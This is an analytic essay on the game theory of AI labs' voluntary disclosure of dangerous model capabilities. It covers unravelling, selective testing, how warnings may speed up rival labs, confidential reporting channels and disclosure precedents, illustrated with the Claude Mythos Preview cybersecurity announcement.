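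In a simple example, a lab's danger score is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and a regulator imposes stricter conditions the higher it expects the score to be. If every lab kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average score of 50. Labs with scores of 0 and 25 would publish to avoid that assumption. The average among the silent labs would then be 75, so labs with a score of 50 would publish as well. The average would rise to 87.5, and labs with a score of 75 would publish too. Only labs with a score of 100 would stay silent, so the regulator would infer that score from silence.

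This argument requires the regulator to be sure that the lab has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if the observer is unsure. Suppose each lab has a score only half the time. If labs with 75 and 100 keep quiet, the average score among silent labs is

(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.1 × 100) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 60.7

Labs with scores of 0, 25 or 50 gain by publishing them, while labs with scores of 75 or 100 do better by withholding them, so that they can't be told apart from labs that have no score.

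With only two states, the effect of silence reduces to one formula. Let p be the prior probability that the model has crossed the danger threshold, and q the chance that the lab has evidence that settles the question. If the model is dangerous, the lab is always silent, because it either has no evidence or hides it. If the model is harmless, the lab is silent only when it has no evidence, which happens with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule,

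belief after silence = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

If q is 0, silence leaves the belief at p. If q is 1, silence raises it to 1, which is complete unravelling.

If q = 0.5 and the priors are those from the five-release example, silence at release 1 raises the regulator's belief from p = 0.2 to 0.33, and the regulator still approves. At release 3, silence raises it from p = 0.488 to 0.66, and the regulator restricts the release.

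At release 2, where p is 0.36, the outcome depends on what the regulator expects. If it expects labs with harmless models to publish their evidence, silence raises its belief to 0.53. It then restricts silent labs, which gives labs with harmless models a reason to publish. If it expects nobody to publish, silence leaves its belief at 0.36, so it approves and nobody needs to publish. A lab can therefore be sure that silence at release 2 will lead to approval only if it is committed to its disclosure plan.

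The table compares four cases at release 3. As before, the regulator loses 3 if it approves a dangerous model and 2 if it restricts a harmless one.

| The lab's position at release 3 | Chance of approval | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to its best test and publishes the result | 0.853 | 1.02 |
| No commitment, but always has conclusive evidence | 0.512 | 0 |
| No commitment, and has conclusive evidence half the time | 0.256 | 0.51 |
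| No commitment, and the regulator can check nothing | 0 | 1.02 |

Commitment benefits the lab here but not the regulator, which would rather face an uncommitted lab that sometimes has good evidence. Part of the reason is that the committed lab chooses a test that misses some dangerous models, while the uncommitted labs in the second and third rows have conclusive evidence.

These figures also assume that a lab can prove its model harmless, which is rarely easy. If labs can prove only that a model is dangerous, a lab seeking approval has nothing it wants to show. Every lab therefore stays silent, and the regulator's belief remains at the prior.

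Unravelling should work better on customers and investors, because a lab can easily show them an ability they want. Suppose a customer thinks a model has a 0.6 chance of having some useful ability, and that a lab could demonstrate the ability half the time if its model had it. If the lab shows nothing, the customer's belief falls to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.43, so silence counts against the lab. The regulator may learn very little from a lab's silence about a dangerous ability.

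Verifiable evidence can sometimes replace commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that a sender without commitment can achieve a committed sender's best outcome only if each state always leads to the same decision. The lab's best plan in the running example does not meet this condition, because the regulator approves four in nine dangerous models and restricts the rest, even though "dangerous" is a single state.

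But suppose there are nine equally likely kinds of dangerous model, and a lab can prove that its model is not of a particular kind. It could rule out five kinds and say nothing about the other four. If the regulator initially put the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.6, this proof would lower it to exactly 0.4, and the lab would win approval two times in three, as it would with commitment. So a lab could get the full benefit of persuasion from reports that are accurate and checkable but do not cover every danger.

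### The timing of voluntary disclosure

A lab that isn't bound to its disclosure plan also chooses when to publish. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer modelled this choice in 2011 for a firm that receives private information at a random time, while investors also learn from public news about the industry. A firm with middling results may hold them back at first, because good public news would improve investors' opinion of it even if it stayed silent, and it could still publish if the news were bad.

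Bad public news can therefore set off a cluster of announcements, while good news slows them down. In the score example, suppose an incident elsewhere raises the score the regulator assumes for a silent lab from 61 to 80. A lab that had been hiding a score of 75 now gains by publishing it. Acharya and colleagues find that the clustering occurs only if firms could have disclosed before the public news arrived.

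Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) study a manager who may receive two results over two periods. They find that investors respond more favourably to a result published in the second period than to the same result published in the first, even though the timing of the manager's results is unrelated to the firm's value. By analogy, a lab with two findings may have some reason to save one for the next release, though it would have to weigh this against being judged more harshly at the current release.

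A planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose a different order. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, consider a new technology whose early users generate evidence about whether it works, while others are tempted to wait and learn from them. The planner can commit to a disclosure policy and can delay evidence but not fake it. Its best policy is to publish bad news immediately and hold back good news until a fixed date. Bad news can stop people from making a mistake, while good news usually just confirms that they should adopt, and the prospect of hearing it soon encourages them to wait.

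This supports rules that require labs to report serious incidents promptly. It is less relevant to what labs find before release, when there are no users to generate evidence.

### One agreed test and others in private

A lab runs many tests and may publish only the favourable results. A legal duty to report does not always prevent this. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% did so within the required year.

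In one model, the sender publicly commits to one test and publishes the result. It can then run more tests in private, up to a limit that only it knows, and disclose whichever results it likes. This fits a lab that agrees on one test with a regulator and runs the rest of its tests in private.

In the paper's main example, applied to a lab, the regulator has three possible responses. It blocks a release if it thinks the probability that the model is harmless is below 1/3, allows it with conditions from 1/3 to 2/3, and allows it freely above 2/3. The lab's payoffs from these responses are 0, 2 and 3, respectively. Suppose the regulator initially puts the probability at 0.2. If the lab were fully committed to its disclosure plan, it would choose a test that raises the probability to 1/3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise lowers it to 0. It would earn 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, compared with 0.2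 × 3 = 0.6 from full disclosure.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the lab can run one more test in private. If the agreed test gives the good result, a lab that can run a second test will use it to find out whether the model is harmless, and will publish the result only if it is. The lab does this because a harmless result could raise its payoff from 2 to 3, and it can hide a bad one. The regulator knows this, so if the lab publishes nothing more, the regulator applies the silence formula with q = 0.5, and its probability that the model is harmless falls from 1/3 to 1/5. It then blocks the release, despite the good result on the agreed test.

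The lab could agree to a stricter test, so that a good result raises the probability to 1/2 and silence afterwards brings it back to 1/3. That would earn it 0.9 on average. The lab can earn at most 1.05 in any equilibrium, according to a formula from Dai and colleagues. The possibility of one private test therefore removes a quarter of what the lab could gain from commitment compared with full disclosure.

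The problem is that the lab would gain from further good news. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by proving any state that is still possible. In the example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 fails this test, because proof of harmlessness would get the lab a better response.

If the regulator can only allow or restrict a model, private tests need not hurt the lab. A "clear" result on the agreed test already wins approval, so the lab gains nothing from further good news. A "flagged" result means the model is certainly dangerous, so no further test could prove it harmless. Dai and colleagues show that cases like this have an equilibrium in which the sender gets its full commitment payoff, however unsure the observer is about the number of private tests.

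The proof for the harder case compares labs that can run different numbers of tests. A lab with one extra test can copy the strategy of a lab without it, then use that test to look for proof that the model is harmless. If labs often ended up at beliefs that were not credible, each extra test would noticeably raise the lab's payoff. Payoffs have a ceiling, so this cannot continue over many steps. The lab must therefore get less than its commitment payoff when the observer thinks many different numbers of tests are reasonably likely.

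In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) reach a conclusion more favourable to the sender, even though every test in their model is private. To apply their construction to the running example, with a prior of 0.6 and a cutoff of 0.4, suppose the lab can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. It runs the same test as many times as it can and publishes one "clear" result if it gets any.

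Because the lab can repeat the test, the test must be stricter than the one a committed lab would use. It clears every harmless model but only two in seven dangerous ones, instead of four in nine. If the regulator took one "clear" result at face value, its belief that the model is dangerous would fall to 0.3. Because the lab may have hidden other results, the belief falls only to 0.4. The lab still wins approval two times in three.

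This result holds only if the lab can run at least one test. If there is a 5% chance that it cannot run any, some labs with harmless models have nothing to show. The regulator cannot approve labs that disclose nothing, because every lab would then disclose nothing. By the averaging rule, the lab's chance of approval is at most 0.95 × 2/3, or about 63%.

With three responses, the two papers seem to contradict each other, because Arieli and Stewart find that the lab can still earn the full 1.2. The papers differ in what the regulator may believe after a disclosure it did not expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the regulator may believe anything. If a lab unexpectedly proved its model harmless, the regulator could still assume the worst and block the release, so labs would have no reason to look for such proof. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to accept conclusive evidence.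 Labs then look for proof in private, which makes their silence suspicious. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their condition for the lab to get its full payoff matches the one about credible beliefs.

It seems more reasonable to assume that the regulator accepts conclusive evidence, but labs may rarely have conclusive evidence that a model is harmless. Arieli and Stewart note that this assumption makes no difference if no test can completely rule out any state. They also suggest that a regulator might distrust unexpected good news because it could infer from an unannounced test that the lab has run more tests than it thought and is hiding other results. Still, their favourable outcome depends on the regulator treating strong evidence of safety as bad news, and it is hard to imagine a real regulator doing this consistently.

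A lab that publishes the result of one agreed test should therefore expect it to count for less if the regulator can make its response stronger or weaker and suspects that the lab has run other tests. The lab could agree to a stricter test or let outsiders verify how many tests it can run. Dai and colleagues show that if the observer knows this number, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by publishing that many results, even if some come from uninformative tests. The lab would then get the same payoff as if it could fully commit to its disclosure plan. The regulator would know that no results were missing, but it would gain nothing from the lab returning to its best plan.

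## When rivals and defenders read the same disclosure

A lab cannot choose who reads what it publishes. If it warns that a model can break into well-defended networks, defenders (the people who maintain and protect software) can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But a rival lab can learn from the same warning that it is falling behind. The theory so far has dealt with only one observer, whereas here the lab wants defenders to act on the warning and would rather the rival did not.

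### The Mythos Preview disclosure

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

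Anthropic publicly disclosed a lot about Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities. The system card was 244 pages long and was the company's first for a model it was not selling, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model built working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

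Anthropic held back most of the vulnerabilities because over 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of them, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Readers therefore know that a document exists and can notice if it never appears.

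A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme for defenders. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it offered vetted security specialists a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions and said it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months. On 21 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing on Core Memory's podcast *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026) and compared the announcement to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). (Anthropic was giving its partners $100 million of free use, though it planned to charge them afterwards.) He also said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, but its cyber version began as a limited preview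 on 7 May, as *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains.

None of this shows that the disclosure made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI had started its programme in February, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and had probably been working on GPT-5.5 for months. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, concludes that public records are not enough to establish whether the disclosure had that effect. Ding cites another case as clearer evidence that labs react to news of progress. OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

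### A warning as news about progress

Ding's model is the closest published match to the choice a lab faces at a release, although it covers only a single warning. The lab privately knows whether it is advanced (has reached a technical milestone) and whether it has verifiable evidence that its AI model is dangerous. If it has evidence, it can publish it as a warning or stay silent. A warning proves the danger but does not directly reveal the lab's progress. Defenders respond with precautions, and the rival either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

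The rival can still draw an inference, because advanced labs are more likely to find dangers. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects turn up evidence of danger. Advanced labs run 70% of the projects that turn up such evidence and 10% of the rest.

Accelerating gains the rival 10 if the lab is advanced, because the rival can still catch up and win some of the market, and nothing otherwise. The rival also loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 if the danger is real, since hurrying makes an accident more likely and the rival would suffer from one too. With no news, the rival puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Its expected gain from accelerating is 2.2 and its expected loss is 3.6, so it keeps to its schedule. After a warning the loss is 6, so the rival accelerates only if it puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 0.6 or more.

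If every lab with evidence published it, that belief would be 0.7 and the rival would always accelerate. But labs can stay silent, and advanced labs have more reason to. Suppose publishing a warning is worth 4 to any lab, counting both the benefit of the precautions and any outside reward. Checking and redacting the evidence reduces the lab's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. An advanced lab has a valuable lead, so it loses 3 if the rival accelerates, while any other lab loses 1. If the rival accelerates after a share x of warnings, an advanced lab therefore warns when its payoff reduction from checking and redacting is below 4 − 3x, and any other lab warns when its reduction is below 4 − x.

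If x were 1, so few advanced labs would warn that the rival's belief after a warning would be only 0.44, too low to justify accelerating. If x were 0, the belief would be 0.7 and the rival would want to accelerate. The equilibrium lies in between, where the belief is exactly 0.6 and the rival is indifferent:

0.7 × (4 − 3x) ÷ [0.7 × (4 − 3x) + 0.3 × (4 − x)] = 0.6

This gives x = 0.606, so the rival accelerates after 60.6% of warnings. Advanced labs publish their evidence 18.2% of the time, and other labs 28.3%. Given the same evidence, a lab with a cost of 3 would stay silent if it were advanced and warn if it were not.

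### Paying labs to warn

Suppose a government subsidises warnings, so that publishing is worth b to the lab instead of 4. The same equation then gives x = b ÷ 6.6, until b reaches 6.6 and the rival always accelerates. Raising b from 2 to 4 doubles both the number of warnings and the share of them that lead the rival to accelerate (from 30.3% to 60.6%), so total acceleration quadruples. The rival's belief after a warning stays at 0.6.

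The rival's belief stays at 0.6 because its response adjusts. If the rival kept accelerating after 30.3% of warnings, the subsidy would lead enough advanced labs to publish warnings that the rival's belief would rise to 0.66. The rival would then want to accelerate after every warning, and many advanced labs would stop publishing them. The process settles when the rival accelerates just often enough to return its belief to 0.6. An official who checked only whether the published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of labs as before would not notice that the rival was accelerating more often.

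The belief is exactly constant only if all rivals have the same cutoff. Ding shows that when their costs differ, the subsidy raises the belief slightly, but warnings and acceleration still increase together for a broad range of cost distributions.

Whether more warnings make the world safer depends on the size of the subsidy. In the example, precautions reduce the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration increases it by 4. Warnings therefore help on balance if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them, which requires b to be below 4.95. Without a subsidy, b is 0.75, and the safest value is about 2.5. When the lab would lose more from an accident, the best subsidy is smaller and may be zero.

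In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if the lab gets no outside reward for them. Issuing a warning uses the lab's resources and speeds up its rival, so the lab publishes only if the resulting precautions lower its own risk by more than the faster rival raises it. Publicity is an outside reward, so it weakens this guarantee. If Altman was right that Anthropic's Mythos announcement was excellent marketing, Anthropic's decision to make it is weaker evidence that it reduced risk.

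When the reward b is small (1 or less), the model also has an equilibrium in which no lab warns, because the rival would treat any warning as proof that the lab was advanced. Ding argues that this belief is unreasonable, since less advanced labs have more to gain from warning.

### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose the lab can also report to defenders without the rival finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public one, so it reduces the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. An advanced lab that goes public gains an extra 0.25 but loses 3 if the rival accelerates, so it is willing to go public only if the chance of acceleration is at most 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.3%.

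In equilibrium, there is an 8.3% chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning. If the chance were higher, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If it were lower, they would all warn publicly, and the rival would want to accelerate after every warning.

The table compares three arrangements. The last column applies Ding's formulas to a case in which labs cannot warn publicly.

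| | Public warnings only | Both channels | Confidential reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report their evidence | 18.2% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Other labs that report their evidence | 28.3% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| Rival's belief that the lab is advanced, after a public warning | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | 60.6% | 8.3% | – |
| Fall in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | 0.024 | 0.159 | 0.125 |

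When labs can report either publicly or confidentially, about a third of the advanced labs that report do so confidentially. The rest report publicly, as do all the less advanced labs. Having both channels is safer than having either alone, because public warnings reach more defenders and now rarely provoke the rival. Subsidies also become less risky, because if the government pays the same amount for either kind of report, the extra benefit of going public stays at 0.25 and the rival accelerates no more often than before.

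With these numbers, if a rule made labs publish every dangerous finding, the rival would accelerate each time and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the rule instead made labs report every finding confidentially, the chance would fall by 0.4 points. Neither figure accounts for labs running fewer tests in response to the rule.

This is a one-shot model, and Ding chose its numbers for illustration instead of calibrating them to data, so the 60.6% and the 8.3% are not estimates of how often a real lab would speed up. The model also assumes that a warning contains only proof of danger. Anthropic published benchmark scores with the warning about Mythos Preview, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning.

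### What a second release would add

Ding's game ends after the rival responds. If the lab later releases another model, the rival does not go back to its original belief of 0.22. It starts from about 0.6 if the lab warned the first time and about 0.2 if it did not. (Silence lowers the belief only a little, because most silent labs have no evidence to publish.)

A rival that starts from 0.6 expects to gain 6 by accelerating. If the danger in the next model is still unproven, the rival expects to lose less than 6, so it would accelerate before the lab disclosed anything, and a second warning could hardly make matters worse for the lab. If the danger proved in the first model clearly applies to the next one too, the rival remains undecided, and a second warning could still lead it to accelerate. If the lab stayed silent the first time, a warning at the second release would be the rival's first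 sign of the lab's progress. On this reasoning, an advanced lab's first warning should hurt it more than its later ones.

The rival's response to the first warning also changes how much the lab can lose. If the rival accelerated and caught up, the lab no longer has a lead, and its loss from further acceleration falls from 3 towards 1. The lab should then warn more readily, and the rival has less reason to chase it. If the rival kept to its schedule, or accelerated without success, the lab keeps its lead, which may have grown, so an advanced lab has at least as much reason to stay silent as before.

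At the first release, a lab that looks ahead will consider that losing its lead could reduce its sales at several later releases. The loss it fears is therefore probably larger than in the one-shot model, and it should be more reluctant to warn. A leading lab might disclose little at first and more once others had caught up, which could look to an outsider like growing candour even if the lab's attitude had not changed. This extends Ding's argument informally, and a full model would have to solve for both sides' plans together.

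### Whether the rival believes the danger

In Ding's model, the rival never doubts the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead considers a rival that may suspect a lab of exaggerating a risk to slow others down. Two labs each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

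In the model, labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. The model also predicts that if a lab discloses selectively to make a danger look worse, its rival will trust the shared evidence less. A warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

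Altman's bomb-shelter comparison suggests this kind of suspicion, though he may just have been defending OpenAI's own preference for broader releases. Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also called it a step up over earlier models.

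The two theoretical models together imply that a rival with a nearly equal AI model is best placed to confirm that a danger is real, but also has the best chance of catching up. A rival far behind is less of a threat but has less reason to believe the warning. Independent testers help because they can confirm a danger without competing to build the next model.

### When a lead discourages rivals

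News of progress can also discourage a rival. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work at each moment, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. When a firm learns that its rival has made a breakthrough, it works less if it has made none itself, but works harder if it has already made one, because it now knows that the two are level.

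The effects can be large. If the patent is worth 1, the cost of effort is half its square, and there is no discounting, Kocourek's equations imply that a firm cuts its effort from about 0.36 to 0.25 when its rival pulls ahead. A firm with one breakthrough raises its effort from about 0.38 to 0.67 when its rival draws level.

A firm should reveal a breakthrough only if its rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. Kocourek finds that firms reveal at once when research is hard and never when it is easy. When the difficulty is in between, each firm would like to reveal but prefers to wait for the other to go first. Once one firm has revealed, the other keeps its progress secret permanently.

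Drug companies seem to behave in roughly this way. Zhang (2023), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual drug projects and found that companies invested less in a disease area after a strong rival announced an early-phase trial there, and more after a weak rival did.

Learning of the lab's lead can encourage or deter a rival, depending on whether it raises or lowers the rival's gain from accelerating. The gain rises if the rival thinks it can still catch up and falls if the lead looks too large to close. Even when the gain rises, the rival accelerates only if the increase outweighs the danger that the warning has confirmed.

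Whether rivals can overcome a lab's lead also determines which labs warn. Ding points out that if the lead were insurmountable, advanced labs would want rivals to know about it. They would then warn more often than other labs, and a warning would be stronger evidence of progress.

A disclosure seems more likely to encourage other leading AI labs than to discourage them. Anthropic itself expected similar capabilities to spread soon, which suggests it thought rivals could catch up. The same announcement might lead a small lab to stop competing in cybersecurity. The size of the potential reward gives leading labs another reason to stay silent, since Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way.

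### Telling governments and defenders first

Confidential reporting lets a lab give different observers different information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a coordinator inside the US government receive evidence of capabilities that could do serious harm. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public learned of the capability. The scheme adapts the way security researchers already report software flaws and could include both compulsory and voluntary reports. The federal government's pre-release access to models now serves part of this purpose for cyber capabilities.

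Defenders may need the model as well as the warning. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker only has to find and exploit the flaw. The attacker keeps this advantage if both get a new model at the same time or if neither does. Defenders get a head start only if they have access first, and the lab has to weigh that benefit against the downsides of delaying general release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the public could use the model.

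Project Glasswing gave defenders this head start, but it was not a confidential channel in Ding's sense. Anthropic announced it publicly, and the launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models. A report that must reach dozens of organisations is hard to keep from rivals. If such reports often leak, they affect rivals much as a public warning would, and the lab loses its reason to use the confidential channel.

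Secrecy between labs can also do harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that risk a shared disaster if their capabilities get ahead of progress in safety. Each may hold back as long as the other does. If a firm can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, so both have more reason to break the arrangement. But more openness does not always help, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that information could make a race more dangerous. In a model summarised in the newsletter Import AI (2026), faster detection of a rival's behaviour can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, though this problem disappears once detection is fast enough.

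The public loses most from confidential reporting. A citizen who sees no warning cannot tell whether the lab found nothing, hid what it found or told the government. Outside researchers cannot check the evidence, and voters cannot judge whether officials responded well. If the government wants its country's labs to stay ahead, officials may have their own reasons to keep an alarming finding quiet.

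Evidence shared with a government need not stay secret, however. Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on Mythos Preview, and Ding suggests that an oversight body could hold complete test records and compare them with what labs choose to publish. A lab could also give its evidence to the government at once, publish a hash of it, and release the document after a fixed period, as Anthropic promised to do for software flaws. The delay would give defenders time to act, and by the end of it the lab might have less of a lead to protect. But the lab would have to publish hashes of routine reports as well as alarming ones, because otherwise the rival could infer from a hash that the lab had found something alarming.

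## Whether earlier disclosures constrain later ones

If a lab publishes a hash or test results after one release but not after the next, readers will wonder what changed. An earlier disclosure sets what observers believe going into the next release. It also shows that the lab has a test for the danger, so publishing nothing next time looks deliberate. Over several releases, the lab can also build or use up a reputation for candour.

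If a lab is bound to a disclosure plan, only observers' starting belief matters, because they already know when the plan requires silence. A lab that decides what to publish after seeing its results must also consider precedents, meaning earlier disclosures that make later silence on the same matter damaging to the lab.

### When a precedent binds

In the five-release example, the chance of crossing the danger threshold is 0.2 per release and the cutoff is 0.4. Suppose a lab that has promised nothing proves at release 2 that its model has not crossed the threshold. The regulator's belief entering release 3 is then 0.2, the chance of a new crossing. Without any disclosure, it would have been 0.488.

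The lab now publishes nothing about release 3. By the silence formula for uncommitted labs, p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)), the regulator's new belief depends on q, the chance it gives to the lab having conclusive evidence about the new model. If q is 0.5, the belief rises from p = 0.2 to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

and the regulator approves. But the report at release 2 showed that the lab can run a test that settles the question. If that raises q to 0.9, the belief is

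0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

and the regulator restricts the release. Out of 1,000 labs in this position, 200 would have crossed the threshold and kept quiet, while 720 of the other 800 would have published their proof. That leaves 280 silent labs, of which only 80 have harmless models.

The table follows a lab that stays silent for two releases after its proof.

| Chance that the lab has new evidence, as the regulator sees it | Belief after silence at release 3 | Belief after silence at release 4 | Silent releases that win approval |
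|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0 |

At release 3, the lab can stay silent and still win approval as long as q is at most 0.625. This limit is lower when capability rises faster. It is about 0.83 if each release has a 0.1 chance of crossing, and about 0.36 if the chance is 0.3. If capability were fixed, the proof at release 2 would permanently lower the belief to 0, and the lab could stay silent at every later release, whatever tests it had.

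Even with q at 0.9, the lab lost nothing by publishing at release 2. If it had kept quiet then, the belief entering release 3 would have been above 0.4, and the lab would have needed new evidence anyway. Publishing too early does hurt a lab, because silence is enough for approval at release 1 and can be enough at release 2. A lab that publishes its proof at release 1 gains nothing at the time, and the regulator may expect another proof at release 2. If the lab actually has conclusive evidence nine times in ten, its chance of approval at release 2 then drops from 100% to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. An uncommitted lab therefore has a second reason, besides the one behind the minimal disclosure policy, to say nothing while it can still win approval that way.

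Who publishes the proof also matters. If an outside evaluator had shown that the model at release 2 was below the threshold, the regulator's belief would still have started from 0.2 at release 3, but the regulator would have learned nothing about the lab's own tests. With q still at 0.5, the lab could stay silent. A lab that expects to want to stay silent later might therefore prefer that an outside evaluator publish the proof.

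A precedent is weaker if labs have innocent reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting to alert a rival. Suppose a third of the labs with reassuring evidence withhold it for such reasons. A q of 0.9 then has the same effect as a q of 0.6 would if none did, and silence leaves the regulator's belief that the model is dangerous at 0.38, just low enough for approval. A precedent may also weaken once a lab has broken it. If a lab that has the test at one release still has it at later ones, one silence lowers the regulator's estimate that the lab has the test from 0.9 to 0.64.

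### Precedent in company disclosure

These numbers only apply the silence formula to the running example, but accounting research has a model of precedent itself. *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) extends the usual theory, in which a firm decides once whether to disclose, to many periods. In the model, a firm that volunteers private information implicitly commits to providing similar information later. It has shown that it can get such information and communicate it credibly, so investors expect more and treat later silence as bad news. A firm that foresees this is less willing to begin disclosing.

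Executives describe a similar worry. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 69.6% agreed that limiting voluntary disclosure helps them avoid setting a precedent that may be difficult to continue, while 14.7% disagreed. This was the most common reason for holding back, ahead of protecting company secrets (58.8%) and avoiding lawsuits (46.4%). One finance chief compared starting a regular disclosure to getting on a treadmill you cannot get off. The survey may overstate this fear somewhat, because it is a more respectable reason to give than wanting to hide bad news.

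A firm that published a forecast last year is more likely to publish one this year. This could be because the earlier decision affects the later one, or because some firms have steady reasons to publish. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* uses a quasi-natural experiment to separate the two explanations, and attributes 70.3% of the correlation over time to the earlier decision itself. The more disclosure depends on earlier decisions, the more strongly it is linked to good performance, as Einhorn and Ziv's theory implies.

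*Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* offers a different explanation, in which past disclosure creates no obligation. Investors' beliefs about a firm's profitability change slowly, so the firm faces a similar decision each time and tends to make the same choice. If investors are assumed to know profitability already, the persistence of forecasting falls by 17% to 27%, which leaves most of it unexplained. A lab's disclosures could likewise look consistent from outside either because its audience starts each release with beliefs carried over from the last one or because earlier disclosures set a precedent.

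### Firms that stopped forecasting

The most direct evidence comes from firms that gave up quarterly earnings guidance, meaning regular public forecasts of their coming profits. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006), in *Is Silence Golden?*, found 96 US firms that announced between October 2000 and January 2006 that they would stop, 24 of which kept giving annual forecasts. The 96 firms' shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement. When Apple stopped giving guidance on iPhone unit sales in 2018, its share price fell 7%.

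When a firm stops publishing forecasts and its share price falls, investors may have correctly guessed that something was wrong, so the fall does not prove that they punish silence itself. Chen and colleagues found larger falls at firms that later performed worse. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Lev, 2008) summarises a study that compared 222 firms that stopped forecasting with 676 that continued. Poor performance was the main reason for stopping, and only a few of the 222 announced the decision.

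The two studies differ on what firms disclosed afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that firms put more information into their next earnings press releases, whereas Lev and his co-authors found that firms cut back on other forward-looking disclosures. The studies measured different things, but their samples also differed, since every firm in Chen's study had announced its decision. Perhaps a firm willing to explain why it is dropping one disclosure is also more willing to offer another. If so, a lab that retires a test and gives its reasons deserves less suspicion than one that drops a test from its system card without explanation.

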